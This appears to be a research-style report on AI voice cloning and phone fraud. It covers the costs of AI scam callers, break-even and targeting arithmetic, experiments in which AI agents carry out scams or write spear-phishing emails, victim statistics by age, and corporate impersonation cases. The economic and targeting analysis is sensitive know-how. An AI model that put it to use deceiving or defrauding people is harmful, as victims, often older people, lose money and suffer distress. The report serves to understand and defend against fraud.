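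A cloned voice could occasionally backfire. The caller posing as a friend under arrest in Mexico had the right voice but used the wrong phrases, and the mismatch helped give the scam away. But a stranger's voice with the same phrases would probably not have worked better, so cloning is unlikely to lower the compliance rate overall.

A familiar voice therefore very probably makes people more likely to comply, but the size of the effect depends on the call. For a short, tearful distress call, a reasonable guess is an increase of zero to five percentage points among people who answer and hear the story. The increase could well exceed ten points in a longer conversation where the victim expects a voice they know. For a workplace request as suspicious as asking for a banking password, the Aburrous experiment suggests an upper limit of about 30 points. The true figure is probably lower because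 some people would also have complied with a stranger.

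## How does voice AI change the costs and targets of phone fraud?

An AI caller costs much less than a caller paid American wages. But by published estimates it costs more than a caller who earns about $2 an hour, so it has probably not yet undercut the cheap labour that large scam operations use. Cost matters because it determines which scam stories and victims are worth a call.

The profit from one phone line is:

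profit per hour = answered calls per hour × compliance rate × average take − cost per hour

The compliance rate here is the share of people who answer and actually pay, and the take is what the gang keeps from each payment. Dividing everything by the number of calls gives the rate at which the gang breaks even:

break-even compliance rate = cost per call ÷ average take

If a call costs $10 and a successful one brings in $1,000, fraudsters break even when one person in 100 pays. At $1 a call, one in 1,000 is enough. A tenfold fall in cost therefore lets them break even with a story that convinces a tenth as many people, or with victims who have a tenth as much to take.

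### What a call costs

Dialling was cheap long before AI. Evgeny Orlov, who designs AI systems, points out in ComNews' *Как ИИ масштабирует телефонное мошенничество в России* (2026) ("How AI scales phone fraud in Russia") that ordinary telephone equipment can dial a thousand numbers at once to find the few people who pick up and don't hang up straight away. Talking to them is the expensive part, because a human caller can hold only one conversation at a time.

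Figueiredo and colleagues calculated what their AI caller, ViKing, would cost a criminal. Calls that asked for secrets lasted 109 seconds and cost $0.39 on average, or about $12.70 per hour of talking. Speech synthesis made up 72% of the cost. The table compares the hourly cost with two wages used in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), a study of fraudulent emails by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues. The human figures cover only wages and assume that the worker never waits between calls.

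| Caller | Cost per hour of talking | Cost of a 109-second call | Break-even rate at a $1,000 take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker on the average US wage | $34.55 | $1.05 | 0.1% |
| ViKing, at 2024 prices | $12.70 | $0.39 | 0.04% |
| Worker on the average global wage | $2.25 | $0.07 | 0.007% |

Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that a successful call costs $0.50 to $1.16, but that assumes people give away secrets as often as their role-playing volunteers did. If one stranger in 100 complied, each success would cost $39.

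Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) reported a similarly low price for a harder task in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*. Their AI caller talked to the victim and operated websites, for example to log in to a bank account and transfer money. It succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts. The successful attempts cost less than $0.75 on average, from $0.12 for a cryptocurrency transfer to $2.51 for a bank transfer. The bank transfer cost the most mainly because the model had to read the bank's long web pages.

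That average excludes failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each success cost about $1.80. More importantly, a researcher played a credulous victim who handed over whatever the caller asked for, so the estimate covers the cost of carrying out the steps of a scam but not the cost of calling people who would have hung up.

### A profit estimate, and a test of it

Heiding and colleagues, who ran the recorded-call experiment, also estimated profits. A human caller at US wages would lose $27 an hour. AI callers built on Llama, OpenAI's voice mode and Play.AI would also lose money, while those built on Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would earn between $1 and $3 an hour. They conclude that the main risk at present is the economics of automation, since they found no sign of superhuman persuasion.

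Building an AI caller would take an engineer an estimated 260 hours, or $16,120 at $62 an hour. To earn that back, the caller would have to phone people continuously for 226 days with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini or 655 with Sesame.

These payback periods seem to assume one call at a time. For ElevenLabs, $16,120 spread over 226 days of 24 hours is $2.97 an hour, the top of the estimated range for a single line. A gang running 100 lines at once would recover the $16,120 in a little over two days, provided enough people answered and were as easy to deceive as the first ones.

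The estimated cost of building the system is also doubtful. The email study contains the same 260-hour figure, which its researchers based on their own work on an email tool. Fang and colleagues needed only about 1,000 lines of code for their tool. The Financial Times opinion article *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time* argues that the job once meant linking several fragile components but now takes a few minutes with voice models that listen and speak directly. Ten hours of an engineer's time would cost $620, which one line earning $2.97 an hour would recover in nine days of continuous calling.

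Whether a human caller is more profitable than an AI one depends largely on the wage. If the voice analysis used the same US wage as the email study, the human caller who lost $27 an hour brought in about $7.50 an hour before wages. At the global average wage, the same caller would earn the gang a profit of about $5.30 an hour, more than any of the AI callers. Heiding wrote in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines on about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voice models, though he expects that to change in the coming years.

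*The AI Fraud Factory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that many of the workers who must get through daily quotas of victims are trafficked people held in compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar, who face punishment if they fall short. The gang still has to house, feed and guard them, but this probably costs less than an AI caller did in 2024.

If the profitable AI callers also brought in $7.50 an hour, they cost roughly $4.50 to $6.50 an hour to run, about half of ViKing's cost or less. The cheapest would have to halve in price again to match a worker paid $2.25 an hour. That could happen soon, and a gang might switch earlier because software needs no recruiting and no building.

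A yield of $7.50 an hour is very low for fraud. The average recorded loss in German grandparent scams and shock calls was about €10,200, so a caller earning that little would succeed less than once every 1,300 hours. Gangs that make a living from such calls presumably earn far more, and the cost of the caller hardly matters to them. Suppose a skilled human gets $10,000 from 0.3% of the people who answer and an AI caller gets it from 0.2%. The human brings in $30 per answered call and the AI $20, and that $10 difference is many times what the gang could save on wages. It would make sense for the gang to keep its best people for the promising targets and use AI for the calls that nobody had time to make.

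### Why scammers tell implausible stories

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses the same arithmetic to explain a puzzle about email fraud. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% of the messages mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country, even though the Nigerian prince scam is so well known that claiming to be from somewhere else would bring more replies.

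Herley argues that the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long, laborious correspondence. People who reply and then back out take up the scammer's time and pay nothing. A ridiculous story drives away nearly everyone who would back out later, so the few who reply are unusually likely to pay. A more plausible email would bring in more replies and more victims, but less profit.

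In his model, a viable target is a person who would pay if the scammer made the effort. Approaching everyone is profitable only if

share of viable targets > C ÷ (G + C)

where C is the cost of approaching one person and G is the net gain from a viable one. The net gain plus the cost is simply the take, so this is the break-even rate again. If 1% of people are viable, the net gain has to be at least 99 times the cost. If an approach costs nothing, the scammer profits as long as there are any victims at all, and this is why spam goes to everyone.

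A scammer who cannot afford to approach everyone has to guess who would pay, and guessing gets much harder as those people get rarer. Herley considered a scammer who, given one person who would pay and one who would not, picks the right one 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay and the gain from each is nine times the cost of an approach, this scammer does best by approaching about a quarter of the population, which reaches 82% of those who would pay. If only one in 100,000 would pay, the scammer can profitably find only a handful of the roughly 2,000 potential victims in a population of 200 million, even when the gain is 100 times the cost. High costs therefore protect most potential victims.

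Herley supported this with a model and a count of emails, but did not test it by sending out different stories and comparing the replies. Scammers may also mention Nigeria because they copy one another.

### What cheap conversation should change

If scammers tell implausible stories to avoid talking to people who won't pay, they no longer need those stories when conversations become cheap.

| | Implausible story | Plausible story |
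|---|---|---|
| People who start a conversation | 20 | 500 |
| People who pay | 5 | 10 |
| Money taken | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $50 | $1,500 | −$20,000 |
| Profit if a conversation costs $1 | $2,480 | $4,500 |

In this invented example, a plausible story becomes the better choice for scammers once a conversation costs them less than about $5.20. People who are confident they can spot obvious scams should then get more calls with plausible stories.

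The sums taken from each victim should fall too. If one person in 200 pays, a gang must take $2,000 from that person to break even on $10 calls, but only $78 on 39-cent calls. People with little money become worth phoning, and gangs have less reason to pick out older people or anyone else in advance.

Voice AI will probably weaken the protection people get from speaking a language few fraudsters know. So far, a gang has needed a Finnish speaker to phone people in Finnish. Text scammers already get around this problem with language models. Frank on Fraud (2025) describes workers who speak only Mandarin and use these models to write fluently to victims in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. An AI caller could do the same over the phone.

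German police figures don't yet show the pattern of more cases and smaller losses that cheap AI callers should produce. Police recorded fewer grandparent scams and shock calls in 2025 than in 2024, and total losses rose. However, victims may be less likely to report small losses, and shock calls may be the last kind of fraud to change because they still need people to voice the relative and collect the cash.

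Scammers still screen their targets. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) is about software that poses as a victim to waste scammers' time and collect information about them. It describes scammers who look for signs in the conversation that a target will not pay, partly to avoid exposing the fragile parts of their operation. They would hardly bother if they lost nothing in a wasted conversation. Herley had suggested such decoys because they make real victims harder to find, but cheap AI callers would weaken that defence because scammers would lose less on each decoy.

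### The parallel with email

The calculations so far are for calls in a generic voice. To call in a relative's cloned voice, a fraudster must also work out whose voice to copy, where to find a recording, and whom to phone. Experiments with spear phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient) suggest that AI can make this kind of research very cheap.

Heiding and colleagues emailed 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, and counted who clicked the link. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails checked by a human. The AI's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the targets. Researching and writing one email by hand took about 34 minutes, while an automated one cost about four cents.

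The tie in click rates between AI and expert emails is weak evidence that they work equally well, because a formatting accident changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of those 11, 72% got a click, compared with about 38% of the other 13, which are too few to rank against the AI emails.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared generic and personalised emails, written by people or by AI, in a much larger experiment with 7,741 participants. Emails written by people did best, but the AI's personalisation cost only about $0.03 per email. Personalised AI emails got 2.4 times as many clicks as generic ones, according to *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work. The participants had had security training and knew they were in a study,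 and the researchers used only simple models, so criminals with better models might do better.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026), which tests how much workplace detail makes such emails believable, warns that a cheap message isn't necessarily convincing. A click also doesn't guarantee a payment. In the email study, Heiding and colleagues assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a median for legitimate businesses, and that each payment brings in $136. Assuming the global average wage, an expert who sends two emails an hour makes $1.20 an hour, and an AI that sends 60 makes $98. Both figures are inflated because they leave out the time needed to turn a click into money.

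AI has such a large advantage in email fraud because it writes 30 times as many emails in an hour as a human scammer. It has no such advantage on the phone, where a three-minute conversation takes three minutes whether a person or an AI is speaking. This is why AI beats even very low-paid scammers by email but, by Heiding's estimate, not yet by voice.

AI can speed up the research before a call as much as it does for email. Heiding and colleagues needed 23 minutes to research one email target by hand, which costs about $13.50 at the US wage and $0.88 at the global wage. Even at the global wage, that is about 13 times the cost of the talking time in ViKing's average call. AI may therefore help distress scams more by identifying a victim's grandson than by imitating his voice. However, the email targets had told the researchers their affiliation and field of work, and it may be harder to connect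 a grandmother's phone number to her grandson's voice.

### What cheap calls cannot buy

Hiya reports that 86% of unidentified calls go unanswered, so a gang dials about seven numbers for each conversation. Call filters also stop many attempts before the phone rings. Analysts at the phone company MTS counted 3.17 billion unwanted calls blocked in Russia in 2025, according to Orlov.

Having its phone numbers blocked can cost a gang more than the AI does. Figueiredo and colleagues treated the price of a US phone number, $1.15 a month, as negligible because a caller can spread it over more than 115 calls. If filters block the number after 20 attempts, about three of which lead to a conversation, it costs around $0.40 per conversation, which doubles the price of a ViKing call. Callers who fake their caller ID don't have to rent numbers, but filters can still block them.

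Moving the money takes work too. Herley notes that criminals may steal banking passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they must recruit and manage money mules, people who pass stolen money on through their own accounts. In his model, a scammer who has the password but can't get the money out loses the cost of the attack. If each payment costs a gang $200 in mules and laundering, no victim with less than $200 is worth calling, even when the calls are free. This limits how small the thefts can get, at least where victims pay by bank transfer or in cash. A gang with 100 mules may also gain little from making ten times as many calls.

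### Are criminals using AI callers at scale?

Most documented uses of AI by fraud gangs in 2025 and 2026 help human workers. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who tracks fraud gangs for TD Bank, showed software tools that manage victims much as a sales team manages customers, with daily targets. One of the tools has voice cloning built in. Still, SmarterArticles quotes Huber as saying that the tools don't automate the scam but "help some poor person do the scamming" by suggesting the most effective reply.

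Other reports describe the same division of labour in text chats. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) covers operations that used language models to run fake dating profiles, pose as investment experts and police officers, and forge documents. In a November 2024 interview quoted by Frank on Fraud, an AI specialist at a criminal syndicate said that the models save time and make the scripts more convincing.

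Warnings about phone fraud go further than their evidence. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the security company Human Security's view that AI makes it much easier to start a scam phone farm, a bank of phones that one operator controls. But a phone farm can run without any AI conversations, and Human Security sells protection against such fraud.

Hiya's call trap remains the strongest sign that automated voices are being used in bulk, but many of the AI voices it detected may have been recordings that could not answer a question. The Swiss NCSC still regards interactive AI voices as isolated cases.

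Criminals could be using AI callers far more than victims notice. The operators of a call trap could test this cheaply by answering some of the calls, asking an unexpected question and publishing how many synthetic voices gave a sensible reply. The result would be the first public estimate of how many scam calls run without a human on the line.

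## Which people are deceived, and which lose the most?

Older people lose the most money to fraud, but US consumer complaints suggest that, per head, they fall victim less often than younger adults. In the FBI's figures for 2025, people aged 60 and over filed 20% of the complaints and bore 37% of the losses. They lose more each time, partly because they have more money.

The losses that an age group reports depend on four things:

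reported losses = people called × compliance rate × average loss × share of losses reported

The compliance rate is the share of people called who pay. Complaint data combine this rate with three other factors, so an age group with high reported losses could be receiving more calls, complying more often, holding more wealth or complaining more readily.

### Complaints and losses by age

The table shows losses from every kind of cybercrime reported to the FBI in 2025, before any refunds from banks. The averages include complaints in which nobody lost money.

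| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.74 billion | $11,400 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.68 billion | $29,500 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |
| No age given | About 218,800 | $4.1 billion | $18,800 |

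The average loss rises with every age group, without a sudden jump at 60. People in their fifties lose nearly six times as much per complaint as people in their twenties. Among people who gave their age, the over-60s bore 46% of the losses.

Losses among people over 60 also rose faster, by 59% between 2024 and 2025, compared with about 12% for everyone else. Investment fraud accounts for more than half of the increase among the over-60s.

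AI does not seem to have shifted losses towards older people. The over-60s bore $352 million of the $893 million in losses that the FBI tags as AI-related, a label for any complaint that mentions AI. That is 39%, close to their 37% share of all losses, and the mix of crimes explains the small difference. Investment fraud makes up 71% of AI-related losses, and the over-60s bear 41% of all investment losses but only 35% of other losses. If AI made no difference to who loses money, their share of AI-related losses would be:

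(71% × 41%) + (29% × 35%) = 39%

Older people filed only 14% of the AI-related complaints, but theirs involved an average of about $112,000, compared with $28,000 for everyone else. They may be less likely to suspect AI, or to mention it when the sum is small. These figures are weak evidence about cloned voices, because the FBI does not break down its $5 million in distress scam losses by age.

### Why older victims lose more

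Part of the gap arises because age groups report different kinds of crime. Nearly a quarter of complaints from people in their twenties concern extortion, with an average loss of about $450. Comparing people who reported the same type of crime narrows the gap.

| Crime type | Average loss, ages 20–29 | Average loss, 60 and over | Share of all losses borne by over-60s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | $14,800 | $47,900 | 52% |
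| Tech and customer support | $15,000 | $48,800 | 49% |
| Confidence and romance, including distress scams | $13,300 | $57,300 | 63% |
| Investment | $26,700 | $207,900 | 41% |

Across all complaints, people over 60 lose nearly eight times as much on average as people in their twenties. In the two types of complaint that most often involve a fake official or technician, they lose a little over three times as much.

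Wealth probably explains much of the rest. Baby boomers, aged about 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth, while millennials hold 11% (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans Over 60*). People over 60 account for 37% to 46% of reported losses, which is less than the boomers' share of wealth alone, so older Americans don't seem to lose more than younger ones relative to what they own.

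The FTC collects complaints about consumer scams more broadly, while the FBI concentrates on internet crime. AARP notes that the two sets overlap, so they should not be added together. The latest FTC figures on older people come from an October 2026 report to Congress. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) says that people aged 60 and over filed 469,597 fraud reports for 2025. About 123,000 of those mentioned a loss, totaling just over $3 billion.

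A few victims account for most of that money. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that 6,769 older people lost $100,000 or more, up from 1,136 in 2020. They were 6% of the older people who reported a loss but bore 70% of the losses, or about $310,000 each, compared with under $8,000 each for the others who reported a loss. Across all ages, an FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* attributes part of the overall increase to more people losing at least $100,000.

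The typical older victim loses far less than the average for older victims, because a few huge losses raise the average. Those losses barely affect the median, which is the middle loss when all are ranked. AARP gives the FTC's median losses for 2024 as $1,000 for people in their seventies and about $417 for those in their twenties. The FTC's December 2025 report to Congress put the median at $1,650 for people aged 80 and over (FTC, 2025).

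Older people typically lose more to a fraud that begins with a phone call than to most other frauds. In 2024, their median loss was $2,210 for frauds that began with a call, compared with $650 for those that began on social media. Among all people over 60, frauds that began on social media accounted for more reports of losses and a larger total loss, but among people aged 80 and over, phone calls were ahead by a wide margin on both measures.

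### Are older people deceived more often?

Older people are deceived more often than younger adults by some kinds of phone fraud, but not by fraud in general. The FTC adjusted its 2024 figures for the size of each age group and found that people aged 60 and over reported losing money less often than people aged 18 to 59. The older group was much more likely to report a fraud in which they lost no money, and about 74% of their fraud reports mentioned no loss.

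The FTC offers two explanations, which could both be true. Older people may be better at spotting fraud, or they may be more willing to report an attempt that failed. Older victims may also be especially reluctant to admit a loss, which would make them look more resistant than they are.

The pattern reverses for certain scams. People aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a tech support scam, nearly three times as likely to report a loss to a prize or lottery scam, and 36% more likely to report one to government impersonation. Of the loss reports in which the scammer first contacted an older person by phone, 40% involved fake businesses and 23% involved fake officials. The FTC does not mention distress scams among the types that stood out, possibly because there were too few of them.

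Complaints can't separate how many calls people receive from how often they comply, but an experiment can, because the researchers know whom they called. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) tested 644 people, with an average age of 85.6, from a long-running study of ageing around Chicago. The participants did not know about the test.

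In October and November 2021, the researchers sent letters from an invented agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, claiming that someone might have broken into the recipient's account. A human caller then tried each number twice, reported suspicious activity on the account, and asked the recipient to check whether a requested change was genuine. Recipients could also phone the agency.

| Response | People | Share |
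|---|---|---|
| Never spoke to the caller | 441 | 68.5% |
| Spoke to the caller but was sceptical and gave nothing away | 97 | 15.1% |
| Spoke without scepticism, or gave personal information | 106 | 16.4% |

The 16.4% overstates how many people did something dangerous, because it includes anyone who merely confirmed that they hadn't changed their account. About 12% shared personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. But only 203 people spoke to the caller, and among them roughly 38% shared personal information and 15% gave the digits.

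Yu and colleagues think real fraudsters would do better because they use the name of a genuine agency. But the letters had prepared people for the call, and few phone scammers do that.

The youngest participant in Yu's experiment was 64, so it can't show whether older people are easier to deceive than younger ones. The nearest comparison is Tu's test at Arizona State University. A recorded message asking for the same four digits possibly tricked 3.7% of the staff overall, and 6 to 10% when the caller posed as the university. Yu used a live caller who phoned twice, which should have raised the share who complied. These differences rule out a direct ranking, but people in their eighties did not do dramatically worse than university employees.

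### Cognition, loneliness and awareness

Age, income, education, loneliness, depression and trust in other people did not differ significantly between Yu's three groups. The income result is weak evidence because the top category began at $75,000 a year, so the researchers could not distinguish comfortable people from rich ones. The loneliness result is also weak evidence about longer frauds, because someone with nobody to talk to may resist a single fake agency call and still send money to a supposed partner after weeks of conversation.

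The groups differed most clearly in scam awareness. The people who went along with the caller scored worst, and this was the only main difference that remained significant when the researchers excluded the 82 participants with dementia. The sceptics also scored higher on financial literacy, answering 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for those who went along.

The evidence on cognition is less straightforward than the paper's summary suggests. In the follow-up comparisons, the sceptics had significantly better cognition than the people who never spoke to the caller, but the paper reports no such difference between the sceptics and those who went along. Dementia separates those two groups more clearly, affecting four of the 97 sceptics and 15 of the 106 who went along. It was as common among people who never spoke to the caller as among those who went along, but not answering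 the phone protected them as well as seeing through the story would have.

These are associations, so they don't prove that teaching people about scams would protect them. The participants were also unusual. They were 92% white and 78% female, with an average of 16 years of education, and had volunteered for years of medical testing.

Studies that include younger adults have mixed results. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype, and lower cognition* sent fake phishing emails to people aged 18 to 100 who thought they were in a study about understanding themselves and others. According to its title, older age, lower cognition and a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease made people more vulnerable. But the results of an email test depend partly on familiarity with computers, which matters little on the phone.

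*Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* looked instead at whether people intended to respond to scams. Regardless of age, how genuine, risky and beneficial an offer seemed was among the strongest influences on that intention. The researchers concluded that younger and middle-aged adults need warnings too. But stating an intention has no consequences, so this study is weaker evidence about behaviour than Yu's calls.

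Voice cloning could put older people at a disadvantage that none of these studies measured. Herrmann's listening test found older adults less sensitive to AI-generated speech than younger ones, and hearing loss would presumably make it even harder to detect over the phone. The caller in Yu's experiment was a stranger with a human voice, so participants didn't have to recognise a familiar voice or detect a synthetic one.

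### Whom do scammers choose?

No complaint database records how many calls each age group receives. Older Americans filed many reports of scams in which they lost no money. Phone scams made up the largest share of these reports, and the callers often pretended to be from Medicare, Amazon or a bank. This could equally mean that older people get more scam calls or that they have more time or inclination to report them.

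A 2026 call-trap experiment tested how scammers treat people of different ages once a call is answered. The researchers randomly assigned fictitious identities to the supposed victims, so the scammers' choice of whom to call could not explain differences in treatment. Scammers spent about 15% more turns on a call for each additional decade of apparent age. At that rate, someone who seemed 80 would get 60 to 75% more turns than someone who seemed 40, depending on whether the effect compounds. The scammers' requests did not change with apparent age.

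Scammers seem to put more effort into the same scam when the target is older, perhaps because they expect a larger payment. This could help explain why older victims lose more, since talking for longer gives a fraudster more chances to overcome doubts. However, the experiment measured effort spent on invented people, so it can't show whether the extra turns of conversation would have brought in any money.

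AI callers reduce that extra effort. If a human gang saves its longest conversations for older voices because its workers' time is limited, a gang with cheap AI callers could spend just as long talking to a 30-year-old. Younger people's losses might then rise faster than older people's, although the 2025 figures so far show older people's losses rising faster.

In some scams, the victim supplies the name of the relative the caller then impersonates. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults in Hong Kong* includes interviews about one such call, known as "guess who I am". One man described a caller who kept saying "uncle, uncle" and never answered when he asked who it was, because the caller was waiting for him to say a name. Once the victim says one, the fraudster can adopt that identity without researching the family. A voice clone would be useless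 in this scam because the fraudster doesn't know in advance whose voice to copy.

Another participant advised hanging up, saying that real friends rarely ask anyone to guess who they are. The interviews describe how the scam works and how some people saw through it, but they can't show how often it succeeds in Hong Kong. People who recognised the trick are also likely to talk about it more freely than people who paid.

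Fraudsters go back to people who have already lost money. In what the FBI calls a recovery scam, someone offers to retrieve the stolen money for a fee, often posing as a law firm or an official. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. People aged 60 and over accounted for 2,529 of the complaints and $541 million of the losses. Both loss figures may include what the victims lost in the original fraud.

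### Who reports a loss?

Most victims don't report the fraud to any authority, and how much goes unreported is very uncertain. The FTC bases its estimate partly on surveys of mass-market fraud, which found that 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. These frauds mostly involved small sums.

The other evidence comes from customer records rather than people's memories. Researchers took the records of nine companies that the FTC had pursued for fraud and checked which customers appeared in the complaint database. On average, 2.0% of customers had reported the fraud in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so this evidence doesn't show what share of the largest losses people report.

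That gap explains most of the uncertainty. Older Americans who reported losing at least $100,000 in 2025 lost about $2.1 billion in total. If everyone who lost that much reported it, that is the group's full loss, but if only 6.7% did, the full loss is about $31 billion. The FTC estimates that fraud cost older people between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, including unreported losses.

The Consumer Federation of America (2026), a US advocacy group, uses FBI data to give a single estimate of $148 billion in losses for people of all ages. Its $6.3 billion estimate for AI-enabled fraud is less precise than it looks. Both estimates are about seven times what victims reported to the FBI, so the AI estimate appears to be the losses the FBI tagged as AI-related, multiplied by a general allowance for unreported losses, and it adds no evidence about how much fraud involves AI.

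Victims of distress scams may report more often than victims of other frauds, because they usually discover the truth as soon as they speak to the relative the caller impersonated. Someone with a fake investment account may not discover the fraud for months.

However, Yu and colleagues suggest that older people may hide a loss because they fear that others will doubt their mental abilities and limit their independence. A grandmother who sent a scammer bail money, for example, may have to tell the relatives who could take over her finances. If such fears grow with age, the complaint figures understate how often the oldest people fall for these calls.

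Relatives file some fraud reports for older people. In 2024, someone else filed 16% of the FTC's reports about people aged 80 and over, compared with about 2 to 4% for people under 60. For the 80-and-over group, the median loss was $6,000 in reports filed by someone else and $1,650 in all reports. Families may notice only the large losses, or people may need more help after losing a lot. Either way, small losses by people who live far from their families are probably the hardest to detect.

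Only about 46% of the FTC's fraud reports for 2025 included an age, so comparisons between age groups assume that older and younger people are about equally willing to state theirs.

### Groups the age tables miss

Fraudsters also choose people by language. In 2025 the FBI warned about criminals who pose as US health insurers and Chinese police to target Chinese speakers in the United States. A caller posing as a police officer needs the right language far more than a particular voice. Immigrants who get these calls may not know how American insurers normally behave, and may hesitate to contact the local police in a second language.

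An age table would list the three Russian-speaking pensioners defrauded in Bavaria in April 2026 only as older victims. The FBI's annual report sorts complaints by age, state and type of crime, categories that would not show that a gang had singled out one language community. This omission will matter more if gangs start using AI callers that speak many languages.

People with public voices face a different risk, because fraudsters use their voices to deceive others. Scammers reportedly copied the sheriff's voice, for example. Another FBI alert from 2025 concerned a messaging campaign that impersonated senior US officials. Loss figures leave out people who are impersonated but lose no money themselves. They may still have to warn colleagues and constituents, some of whom may later distrust a genuine call.

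Relatives whose voices fraudsters copy are in a similar position, but they have no press office. A grandson may learn that someone used a video he posted to defraud his grandmother. Nobody seems to have measured how often this causes distress or how long it lasts, and the published experiments with clones of relatives are far too small to show either.

### Harm without a financial loss

A fraudulent call can harm someone who loses no money. Gary Schildhorn kept his $9,000, but he had believed that his son was in serious trouble. The police assistant in Düsseldorf was sure that the sobbing caller was her daughter. Neither case would add to recorded losses. In calls like these, a convincing clone could increase the harm even if it did not increase the compliance rate.

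People who lose money to fraud can suffer other harm too. Yu and colleagues cite research that links fraud to depression, hospitalisation, loss of independence, suicide and early death. These links don't prove that fraud caused all of this harm, because people who are already ill or isolated may be easier to defraud. Older victims also have less time and fewer opportunities to earn the money back, so the same loss can do more lasting damage at 80 than at 30.

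## What do companies and banks bear?

Organisations lose billions of dollars a year to impersonators but rarely mention AI when they report the fraud. Most of the damaging calls of 2025 very probably came from humans speaking in their own voices. When fraudsters steal from a bank customer, who bears the loss depends on the country and on whether the customer made the payment personally. UK banks now refund about two-thirds of what individuals lose to authorised payment fraud, while larger companies have no general right to a refund.

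Fraudsters can use voice AI against an institution in three ways. They can pose as an executive and tell staff to pay someone, pose as an employee and ask the IT help desk for a new password, or copy a customer's voice and use it with the customer's bank or a merchant. A clone helps most when the listener expects a particular voice. A finance clerk may know how the chief executive sounds, but a help desk worker at a large company has probably never heard the employee who is calling.

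### Posing as an executive

The FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only 135 of them, about one in 180, mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million. That figure includes fraud by chatbot-written email and leaves out losses where the victim never suspected AI.

The AI-related complaints reported an average loss of $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all business email compromise. Fraudsters may save the extra work of cloning for companies that can pay more, but with only 135 AI-related complaints, a few very large losses could also explain the gap.

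British banks recorded 197 cases in 2025 in which fraudsters posed as a chief executive or other senior official, usually by email. The fraudsters took £5.6 million, less than half the 2024 sum, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Fraudsters who tricked businesses into paying invoices to the wrong account took £28 million, five times as much, and did not need to imitate a familiar voice.

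The Swiss NCSC reports that some scammers now search online for recordings of a company's boss and then phone its employees, because a call can be more convincing than an email. In a few cases they have also faked the boss on video. The NCSC expects such attacks to spread, mainly to companies that publish staff details and videos of their employees.

### The UK energy firm and Arup

The evidence that the attackers used cloned voices or faked video is stronger in one of the two best-known cases than in the other. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (Erukude, Marella and Veluru, 2026) lists both as such attacks but does not examine the evidence.

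In 2019 the UK subsidiary of a German energy company lost $243,000 after a caller who sounded like the parent company's chief executive pressed a senior manager to make an urgent payment to a supplier. The money went through a Hungarian account to Mexico. The public details come from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which told the Wall Street Journal that the manager had recognised the boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The insurer believed the criminals had used commercial voice software.

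That was an inference, since nobody seems to have published a recording of the calls or found the software, and a human mimic can also copy an accent and a melody. Holding a live conversation in a cloned voice was also much harder in 2019 than it is now. The case is therefore weak evidence that a machine produced the voice, though it is good evidence that a voice resembling the boss's can get a payment approved.

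The evidence for the second case is much stronger. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police described the fraud, and Arup confirmed in May 2024 that the criminals had used fake voices and images. A human impersonator could not easily have imitated the faces of several people the employee knew.

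Police believed the criminals had made the fakes in advance by adapting existing video footage. They said the figures on screen mostly gave orders and did not converse with the employee. If so, Arup fell for prepared fakes on a video call, not for real-time voice conversion on the phone. The case also doesn't show how much the voices, rather than the faces, contributed to the deception. The employee had at first been suspicious of an email about a secret transaction, but the meeting removed the doubt.

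One loss of that size would equal more than four-fifths of the FBI's 2025 total for AI-related business email compromise. A single successful attack could therefore nearly double the annual figure, so a jump next year would not necessarily mean that cloned voices had become common.

### Posing as an employee

In a help desk attack, the caller wants access to the company's systems, and the losses come later from stolen data, extortion or disruption. Voice phishing has become a common way to get that access. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), by Google's security company Mandiant, attributes 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated for clients in 2025 to voice phishing, second only to software flaws at 32%. The share that began with a phishing email fell from 14% in 2024 to 6% in 2025.

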